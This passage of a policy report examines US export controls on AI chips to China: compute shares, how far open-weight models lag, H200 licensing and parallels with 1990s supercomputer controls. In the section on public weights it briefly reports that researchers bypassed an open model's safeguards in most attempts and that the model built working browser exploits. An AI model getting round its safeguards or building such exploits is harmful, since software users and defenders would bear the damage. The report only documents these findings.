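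Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require some limits on research, and points out that few people can currently advance the frontier. He admits that these limits would be hard to enforce, particularly if researchers moved abroad or AI systems began to do the research themselves. Chip export controls include no comparable limits on research.

If a developer releases a capable model's parameters, others can get that capability the same day instead of waiting for training costs to fall. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and anyone who downloads one needs only enough hardware to run it.

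### The leader improves too

The better chips and algorithms that help other developers match an existing capability also help the leading developers go further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers train a model to a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level than before. Developers of all sizes gain from both, but one with a hundred thousand chips will probably discover new capabilities before one with a thousand. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) adds that falling costs help large investors keep their lead.

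Cheaper computing does not close a gap by itself. If the leader has ten times the follower's computing power and both become three times as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. The leaders are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and better price-performance accounts for most of the remaining growth.

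A permanent lead can still be a short one. If the leader's training computing grows g-fold a year and the follower's keeps pace, the follower reaches each level of capability later by

lag = ln G ÷ ln(g × a)

With a tenfold gap and g = 5, the lag is about ten months if a is 3 and seven months if a is 10. The lag stays constant while both sides' computing grows at the same rate. If the follower's computing grows only 2.5-fold a year, the gap doubles annually, reaching 320-fold after five years, and the lag at a = 3 grows to just over two years. Controls that slow the growth of a rival's chip supply can therefore affect a race more than they affect access to any single capability. But the leaders may not be able to sustain their own pace, because Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

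MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, disputes that the lead lasts. It argues that each additional dollar spent on training brings less improvement, so "meek" models with small budgets eventually perform nearly as well as the best. The scaling trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured shows why this could happen. In their experiments, ten times as much computing removed about 19 percent of the avoidable prediction error, which is a large improvement when much of that error remains but makes almost no difference once both models have nearly eliminated it.

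Whether this happens depends on how much small reductions in error matter. A slight improvement might let a model complete a long task that it used to fail. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. The index shows no slowdown, although nobody knows whether a one-point gain matters as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

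### Fixed dangers and continuing contests

Which calculation matters depends on what the controls are for. Some dangers stay the same as computing improves. Designing a first-generation nuclear weapon took the same computations in 1998 as in 1950, and by 1998 a personal computer could do them. Similarly, a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon would stay just as dangerous after the leading developers had moved on to better models. For such dangers the access effect decides the outcome, and hardware controls can at most delay the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to prepare defenses, since the largest developers will probably discover a dangerous capability before others can reproduce it. The published version of their paper adds that governments could intervene directly to stop the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities.

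In other cases the two sides compete. A navy that can detect last decade's submarines is still at a disadvantage if its rival has built quieter ones. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software is less useful if the defender has already repaired them with the help of a better system. In such contests a lead can be valuable for as long as it lasts, even though the follower's systems improve every year. A ten-month lead may be decisive when software weaknesses appear and disappear within weeks, but may be worth little to an air force that takes fifteen years to replace its aircraft.

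Defenders don't always benefit from having better AI than attackers. Even a much better model may not help a government stop an epidemic if vaccines still take months to manufacture and distribute. The attacker then needs only a fixed level of AI capability, however large the government's lead.

The delay also depends on the size of the initial gap. With h at 1.49 and a between 3 and 60, a country with a tenth of the computing power needed for a fixed capability waits between six months and a year and a half to reach it. A small group with a thousandth of the computing power waits between one and a half and almost five years. High computing requirements therefore provide more protection against terrorists than against China.

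## Whether a shortage of computing holds back Chinese AI

A control on hardware makes sense only if rivals need that hardware for something important. This was the first of the three premises in the 1995 Stanford study. By then, many military tasks no longer needed controlled computers, because their requirements were fixed and ordinary machines had become powerful enough to meet them.

Some AI tasks also have fixed requirements, such as finding a way to break into a particular program. But most of the demand for AI chips comes from activities that can always use more of them. Larger training runs produce better models, and serving more users takes more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and that experts expect the number to reach perhaps millions by 2030. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, says they are in "perpetual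 catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

### How far behind the models are

If a shortage of chips matters, Chinese models should be worse than American ones. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only over a network. This is a fair substitute for comparing the two countries' models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

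*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

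The size of the gap depends on the date used to measure it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Measured from that date, the gap was 52 days, which is the better figure for comparing what developers in the two countries can do.

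Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI has its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short hacking tasks and simulated company networks to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on newer and better-defended networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

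| Test | Source | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 |
| General index | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 |
| Simulated networks | AISI | July 2026 | Nearly 7 |
| Newer simulated networks | AISI | December 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| Cybersecurity index | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |

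One reason for the differences is that developers can prepare for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* quotes Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, as saying that closed models tend to be "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores.

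The gap also tends to be larger on long tasks, where a model must carry out many steps without help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports tests of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in July 2026. On a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in a web browser's software, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which on AISI's newer networks matched an American model from June.

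### Models that nobody outside can use

All these comparisons depend on when the public, or at least an outside tester, could first use a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and cybersecurity provides a clear example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave it only to selected organizations that defend important systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in August, was also strong at building such attacks. A comparison of only publicly sold models would leave out the months when Mythos Preview was in use but not on sale to the public.

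The gap between the two countries is therefore probably larger than their released models suggest, although outsiders can't tell by how much. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but holding back a finished model means giving up revenue from an expensive training run, and American companies can better afford to do that. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

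### Each country's share of AI computing

The hardware gap is much larger than a few months' lead suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an estimate made by tracing new chips through customs records to the country where they end up, and adding the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives more figures from the same study. Epoch AI has also added up the performance of GPU clusters by location, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by the nationality of their buyers.

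| What the figure counts | Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing added since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing added in the first half of 2026 | 何 | 78% | |
| GPU clusters in May 2025 | Epoch AI | About 75% | 15% |
| Leading AI chips owned at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | | Just over 5% |

The lowest figure for China's share of the world's stock, 5 percent, probably leaves out smuggled chips. At the end of 2025, 5 percent was about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to what China had made or legally imported by then. Adding the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in raises China's share to about 8 percent. None of the figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

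Chinese sources sometimes give a much higher share. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that China has 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 percent. The estimate seems to cover all kinds of computing, so it is a poor guide to AI. Counting AI chips regardless of speed also overstates China's share, because China has about 18 percent of them, according to 何, but relies more on slower chips.

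The imbalance is clearest in individual companies and sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as all of China, including smuggled chips. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

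Export controls are only one cause of the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese AI companies, particularly startups, to limited capital as well. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Without controls, China would still have less AI computing than the United States, though the gap would be smaller.

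### What Chinese developers say

Some Chinese developers blame the controls for holding them back. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making inference scarce or expensive. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after its R1 model succeeded in early 2025, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

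DeepSeek's decision to limit its service is stronger evidence of a shortage than complaints about a ban from people who want to buy chips, because it meant turning away customers. But AI Frontiers cites press reports from the same period that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused. Many medium-sized data centers weren't stable enough to serve models at scale, and state-owned companies had often managed them badly. China could therefore have idle chips while its best developers are short of them. If so, the national totals overstate what those developers can use, and better management could ease the shortage without more chips.

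The shortage may also affect which models companies release. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) points out that between late July and K3.1 Pro's release in October, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which put speed and low cost ahead of ability. A lack of chips could explain this, but so could customer demand for cheap models.

### How a country with fewer chips keeps up

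Training computing grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve three- to tenfold, so a country with a seventh to a ninth of its rival's computing power should be only six to ten months behind. China's gap on cybersecurity and private benchmarks is close to that. Lambert, as 4o4-ai quotes him, finds it "surprising" that closed models have not pulled further ahead, but only the gaps on public tests, at three or four months, are clearly shorter than this estimate.

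The calculation is crude, because it treats a country's total computing as if it set the size of each training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls can affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. Matching Grok 4's training run, the largest known, would take about 150,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days. That many chips would be roughly 8 percent of the computing China had at the end of 2025. A company with access to them could match the run, but China could not support many such companies. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a single one would soon take 40 percent of that 2025 stock.

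Chinese developers also have an incentive to use their chips well. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design changes, according to 佘. These include a new optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and a network that activates only a few of its specialized parts for each piece of text. Such methods can save computing, but American companies can adopt whatever Moonshot publishes, so the methods alone don't explain a closing gap.

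Another explanation is distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models. Chip controls have no effect on this. Anthropic, which competes with these Chinese companies, wants the US government to disrupt their distillation and tighten controls on computing. According to 佘, American security agencies and OpenAI also acted publicly against distillation in the autumn of 2026.

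Moonshot denies that K3 was a copy of existing models. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro as further evidence against the accusation, because Moonshot improved its model after the American companies strengthened their defenses. Raschka's figures support this to some extent, since K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses went up, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defenses work. The two releases make it unlikely that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, though distillation may still have helped.

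Distillation is least useful when the leader learns from something other than published answers. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more of this feedback, and it needs many chips to serve those users.

Finally, China has more chips than the controls suggest. Its companies bought A800s, H800s and H20s while these were legal, rented chips abroad and received smuggled ones. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, and RAND criticizes Washington for taking months to act on warnings about chips suited to running models. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would have done. But strict controls might not have widened it greatly. By the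 same crude calculation, losing the smuggled third of China's computing would have put its developers only one or two months further behind.

No Chinese developer publishes a full account of its computing, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these explanations contributes. The arithmetic of fast progress is probably the main reason the gap is small, because it would apply even if Chinese developers had no smuggled chips and never used distillation.

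### After the weights are public

Chip controls restrict training a model much more than running a finished one, which takes only a few chips. Kimi K3, for example, is among the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and barely fit in the memory of two servers with eight H20 chips each.

An attacker can also do serious damage with only a few chips. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. It succeeded against six releases of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. At October's rental prices,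 $1,000 would pay for a server with eight H100s for just under two days.

Developers of closed models can monitor their users, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model. The US government can also intervene. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a license to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

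Nobody can do this with a model whose weights are public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. Barnett argues that to contain a dangerous model after its release, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, and could never be sure every copy was gone. Tasks that a published model can already do are in the same position as the military applications that ordinary computers could handle by 1995.

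Chip controls can still affect when such a model appears. If they slow Chinese developers by six months, they also delay the best open-weight models for everyone, since those developers publish them. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic used it that way. Anthropic says the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. This benefit depends on the best American models staying closed and on defenders fixing the weaknesses they find.

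### Why the number of chips still matters

A few chips can run one copy of a model, but running millions of copies takes millions of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies in being able to run more copies. Parrack estimates the advantage in AI computing at nine to one and thinks it matters more than a lead of a few months in research. If both countries had equally good models and used their chips equally well, the United States could run nine times as many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in companies or, if necessary, for the military.

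AI research needs many chips because developers test many ideas before a training run, and those with more chips can test more at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. A developer with a tenth as much has to run fewer experiments or turn users away. As models take over more of the research, the number of chips will increasingly determine how many researchers a developer has. China's lag of a few months could then grow, because the country with more chips would also improve its algorithms faster.

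The controls seem to have most clearly affected deployment outside China. AI Frontiers found in mid-2025 that Chinese cloud companies had built hardly any AI infrastructure abroad. The one known deal, for 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Malaysia, fell through when the Malaysian government withdrew its announcement. Inside China, the shortage has not prevented heavy use of AI. Li cites a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that the country will process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or about 200,000 per person per day. The institute expects more than 35 quintillion in 2030, a 350-fold increase that would take far more computing even if models became much more efficient.

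How much this disadvantage matters depends on what people use AI for. AI Frontiers suggests that China would do better if most of the economic value came from specialized products, which may need less computing than general-purpose models. Lambert expects open models to become more widely used for repetitive office and business tasks, where a cheap model is good enough.

Parrack considers the objection that the Chinese government might pool the country's computing while American companies continued to compete with one another. With all the computing it had at the end of 2025, China could have built one developer slightly larger than OpenAI. That would have been enough to compete for the best model or to run a major military program, but it would have left almost nothing for the country's other companies and users.

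## What controls cost and the pressure to relax them

Goodman and colleagues called a technology controllable if governments and sellers could track and restrict it at a tolerable cost. The government pays for licensing officers and inspectors, companies lose customers, and allies lose trade and may face retaliation. If any of them decides the cost is too high, a control can fail even though the technology is still easy to restrict. The cost they will tolerate depends on how much they fear the buyer, and that fear can fade, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed.

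### Who stopped paying in the 1990s

Workstation makers had the strongest commercial reason to object. By 1993 the threshold of 195 Mtops covered their ordinary products. The paperwork for each sale could easily use up a workstation maker's profit, while traditional supercomputer makers could afford it because they sold few machines at high prices.

The Clinton administration wanted to increase exports, and in September 1993 it made looser computer controls part of its national export strategy. The Commerce Department both promoted American exports and ran the controls, as it still does.

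Until it disbanded in 1994, CoCom, the committee of Western allies that coordinated the controls, let any member block another's sale of a controlled item. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has no such veto. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as essentially a forum for exchanging information. Its 42 members include Russia, it names no target countries, and each government decides for itself what to sell.

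The United States still needed Japan, the only other country with major supercomputer manufacturers. In 1993 and 1994, Japan was the stricter of the two and refused to raise the threshold as far as Washington wanted, although competing suppliers might be expected to loosen their controls for fear of losing sales to each other.

### The diffusion rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also placed new controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen close allies got generous exceptions, while most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, faced limits on how many chips they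 could buy.

The rule therefore burdened many friendly countries to stop chips from reaching a few hostile ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew it in November 2026. Some exporters evidently misunderstood what the announcement covered. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies still needed a license to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if its data center was elsewhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023.

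### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. By August the government had reversed the decision, reportedly because China agreed in return to relax its own controls on critical minerals. Nvidia also agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lind and Mastanduno argue that trading controls for concessions undermines the controls' purpose, which is to limit a rival's military power. Restricting chips also exposes the United States to a loss of minerals, a risk it didn't face in the 1990s, when China had no comparable supplies to withhold.

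In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on January 15. The chips must stay within limits on speed and memory, and the exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

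The easier terms apply only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed on November 19, 2026, that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the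 approved chips have about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026.

CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS had approved licenses for some of these buyers before the Pentagon listed them, which makes the finding less damning.

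### Beijing limits its own purchases

BIS marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped", and China's own government seems to have kept most of the chips out of mainland China. In July 2026 Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. The officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and run the finished models on Chinese processors. Analysts consulted for Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

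The first deliveries were small. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) added that most of the chips each company had an American license to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

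| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| BIS approved by May 2026 | 879,868 | Inquisitr |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Beijing might admit | Under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| Several large internet companies each received | About 10,000 | AsiaOne |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Unless the Hong Kong figure is too high, most of the stockpile must have come from earlier quarters or other sellers.

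If it is right, Beijing could add more than half a year's worth of domestic chip production to China's supply by letting in American chips. Chinese companies would welcome that. By the end of October, an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. For now, the Chinese government is bearing part of the burden of keeping American chips out.

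Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. American policy still allowed the sales, but as of early December they had largely stopped.

### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia can afford to stop selling data-center chips to China. Its quarterly revenue was $115.84 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). China accounted for $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter without any data-center chip sales to China.

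The cost is low partly because, for most of 2026, customers outside China wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, so Nvidia could sell them the chips it couldn't sell in China. If the surplus of servers that appeared in late November lasts, China will become more valuable to Nvidia, and the company will have more reason to lobby for relaxing the controls.

Sales under the licenses also understate what China would buy. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, for over $35 billion. The orders are worth nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed China sales in the latest quarter, though some may not become sales.

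Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pushed for more exports to China. He resigned in November 2026, and lawmakers prepared to question him. The company's board then created a committee on national security and export controls. No one knows whether Nvidia's next leader will press as hard for exports.

### November 2026 and the bills in Congress

The rule BIS announced on November 16 tightened controls on overseas data centers and on shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, but left the January policy on H200s in place. The government was therefore willing to license a chip for a Chinese company in China while making it harder for that company to rent the same chip abroad. BIS issued the rule to take effect before the public could comment. Much of the cost falls on data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters, which, as Johnson notes, must investigate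 their customers and those customers' owners.

Some members of Congress want to make it harder to relax the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The Chip Security Act, which deals with the location of chips, and the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with their rental, had also not become law by early December.

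Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate included it in a defense bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version in December. The January rule for the H200 contains a similar condition, though a later administration can change a rule much more easily than a law.

The 1997 law on computer exports showed that Congress can keep a control in place after the executive branch has lost interest in it, but can't easily stop an administration from raising the threshold until the control covers very little.

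### Lewis's case that the 1990s are repeating

In a 2026 essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the technology policy specialist James Lewis argues that controls on high-performance computers failed for reasons that apply equally to AI chips. Faster products made the thresholds obsolete, buyers combined weaker chips, and China invested more in making its own. He expects today's controls to leave China with a stronger chip and AI industry.

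Lewis supports this with examples of other American controls that he thinks backfired. After Washington stopped exporting satellites and their parts to China in the late 1990s, European governments funded parts that contained nothing American. Manufacturers then advertised their satellites as free of US export restrictions. American software companies lost ground to foreign ones until the government lifted its encryption controls in 1999. When the United States refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkey developed its own and became a major exporter.

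In most of these cases other countries could already make the product or soon learned how, and the control mainly determined who got the sale. AI chips are different because China's factories will supply about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no supplier outside the group of allied countries can fill the gap. Lewis's examples also leave out other causes. American machine tool makers were already losing to Japanese competitors in the early 1980s, but Lewis says controls drove them out of business.

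In his argument about computers, he is right that BIS has to keep revising its thresholds. But the January 2026 change came from a decision to allow exports of the H200, not from ordinary products reaching the thresholds.

The RTX Pro orders are the best current example of combining weaker chips. If each card scores just under 4,800, the limit for chips not meant for data centers, 3 million of them would match about 900,000 H100s in raw speed, although poor links between the cards would make them less useful for training. This is a large gap in the controls, but Nvidia makes all of these cards, so the US government could restrict the next shipment. It could not do this with the clusters of 2000 because their parts came from many countries.

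His third point, that denying China chips encourages it to make its own, is only partly right, because China now restricts American chips even when the United States allows their export.

Lewis concedes that a few controls have worked, including those on parts of military jet engines. He thinks they worked because they focused on the knowledge needed to make the engines as well as on the finished product. Chipmaking equipment is more like jet engines than workstations, since ASML needed decades to learn how to make EUV machines. By his reasoning, controls on that equipment are more likely to work than controls on chips.

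### Lind and Mastanduno's case from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno draw their lessons from the whole Cold War. They argue that lists of controlled goods grow, enforcement weakens and allies begin to defect.

In their account, control lists grow because governments can't cleanly separate civilian from military technology, they use controls to punish unrelated behavior, and politicians want to look tough. During the 1980s, the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that were sold worldwide. The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies, then widened the chip controls in 2023 and 2024. A former official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

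This fits the years up to January 2025 better than what followed. Lind and Mastanduno thought the list would probably keep growing under Trump. Instead, his administration dropped the diffusion rule and allowed exports of the H20 and H200, then later tightened the rules on data centers. The 1990s supercomputer controls also shrank, as Washington kept raising the threshold. Controls seem to expand when relations with the target worsen and contract when governments want trade or a deal. This instability also hurts companies, as firms complained during the Cold War, because they can't plan around rules that change every few months.

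CoCom's enforcement record was poor. Members requested thousands of exceptions every year during the 1970s. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had about a thousand intelligence officers working abroad to steal technology. The Pentagon estimated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Lind and Mastanduno think China is an even harder target, because its companies are much better than Soviet ones at using foreign technology. They cite its success in solar panels and batteries. This is a serious argument about industry in general, but it has been weaker in chipmaking so far, because a stolen accelerator design is of limited use to a country that lacks the machines to manufacture it. Lind and Mastanduno also treat DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as evidence against the controls, although DeepSeek had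 trained its best-known base model on H800s that it could buy legally under the 2022 rule.

Lind and Mastanduno's evidence about allies is stronger. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and can also retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom members adopted restrictions at the same time, but the United States now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the resulting delays to stockpile equipment. South Korea had no export control law of its own for advanced chips when they wrote. The Dutch government declined to get involved when the United States objected to ASML's sales of older lithography machines to China.

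The United States can compensate for reluctant allies with its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, TSMC and Samsung can't safely ignore the rule. During the Cold War, similar attempts to control allied companies outraged European governments, and Lind and Mastanduno expect the same resentment now. Washington has also had to grant waivers so that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix can keep supplying their factories in China.

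So far the allies have left gaps in the controls but haven't abandoned them. China can buy some Japanese and Dutch equipment that American companies can't freely sell, such as tools for stacking chips, but no allied government has let it buy an EUV machine. Each of these gaps weakens one control, but an EUV sale would threaten the whole policy.

### The answer from supporters of strict controls

People who favor strict controls blame much of this history on bad enforcement and premature concessions. A control doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno also cite this figure, although they think the Soviet economy's failings were probably more important. In AI, a two-year delay would span several generations of models.

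McGuire, who argues for restricting both chips and equipment, based his warning about H200 sales on a hypothetical three million chips. Companies later applied to sell 3.4 million. He thinks the revenue Nvidia would gain is small compared with the advantage the United States would give away.

Supporters of strict controls have a strong argument that the cost to companies is low, at least while chips are scarce. Beijing's restrictions pose a harder problem for them. If China is going to refuse most H200s anyway, banning them again would cost Nvidia little but would also keep few chips out of China. The benefit of a strict policy would then depend on stopping smuggling and rentals, which takes far more inspectors than refusing licenses does.

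### Enforcement and the size of the trade

Licensing takes little work because the legal market has few buyers. The approvals that EconoTimes lists cover 572,000 chips for nine buyers, counting subsidiaries separately. Bureau of Industry and Security officials expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year. In fiscal 1995, by comparison, the government approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers, and most of those licenses must have covered only a few machines.

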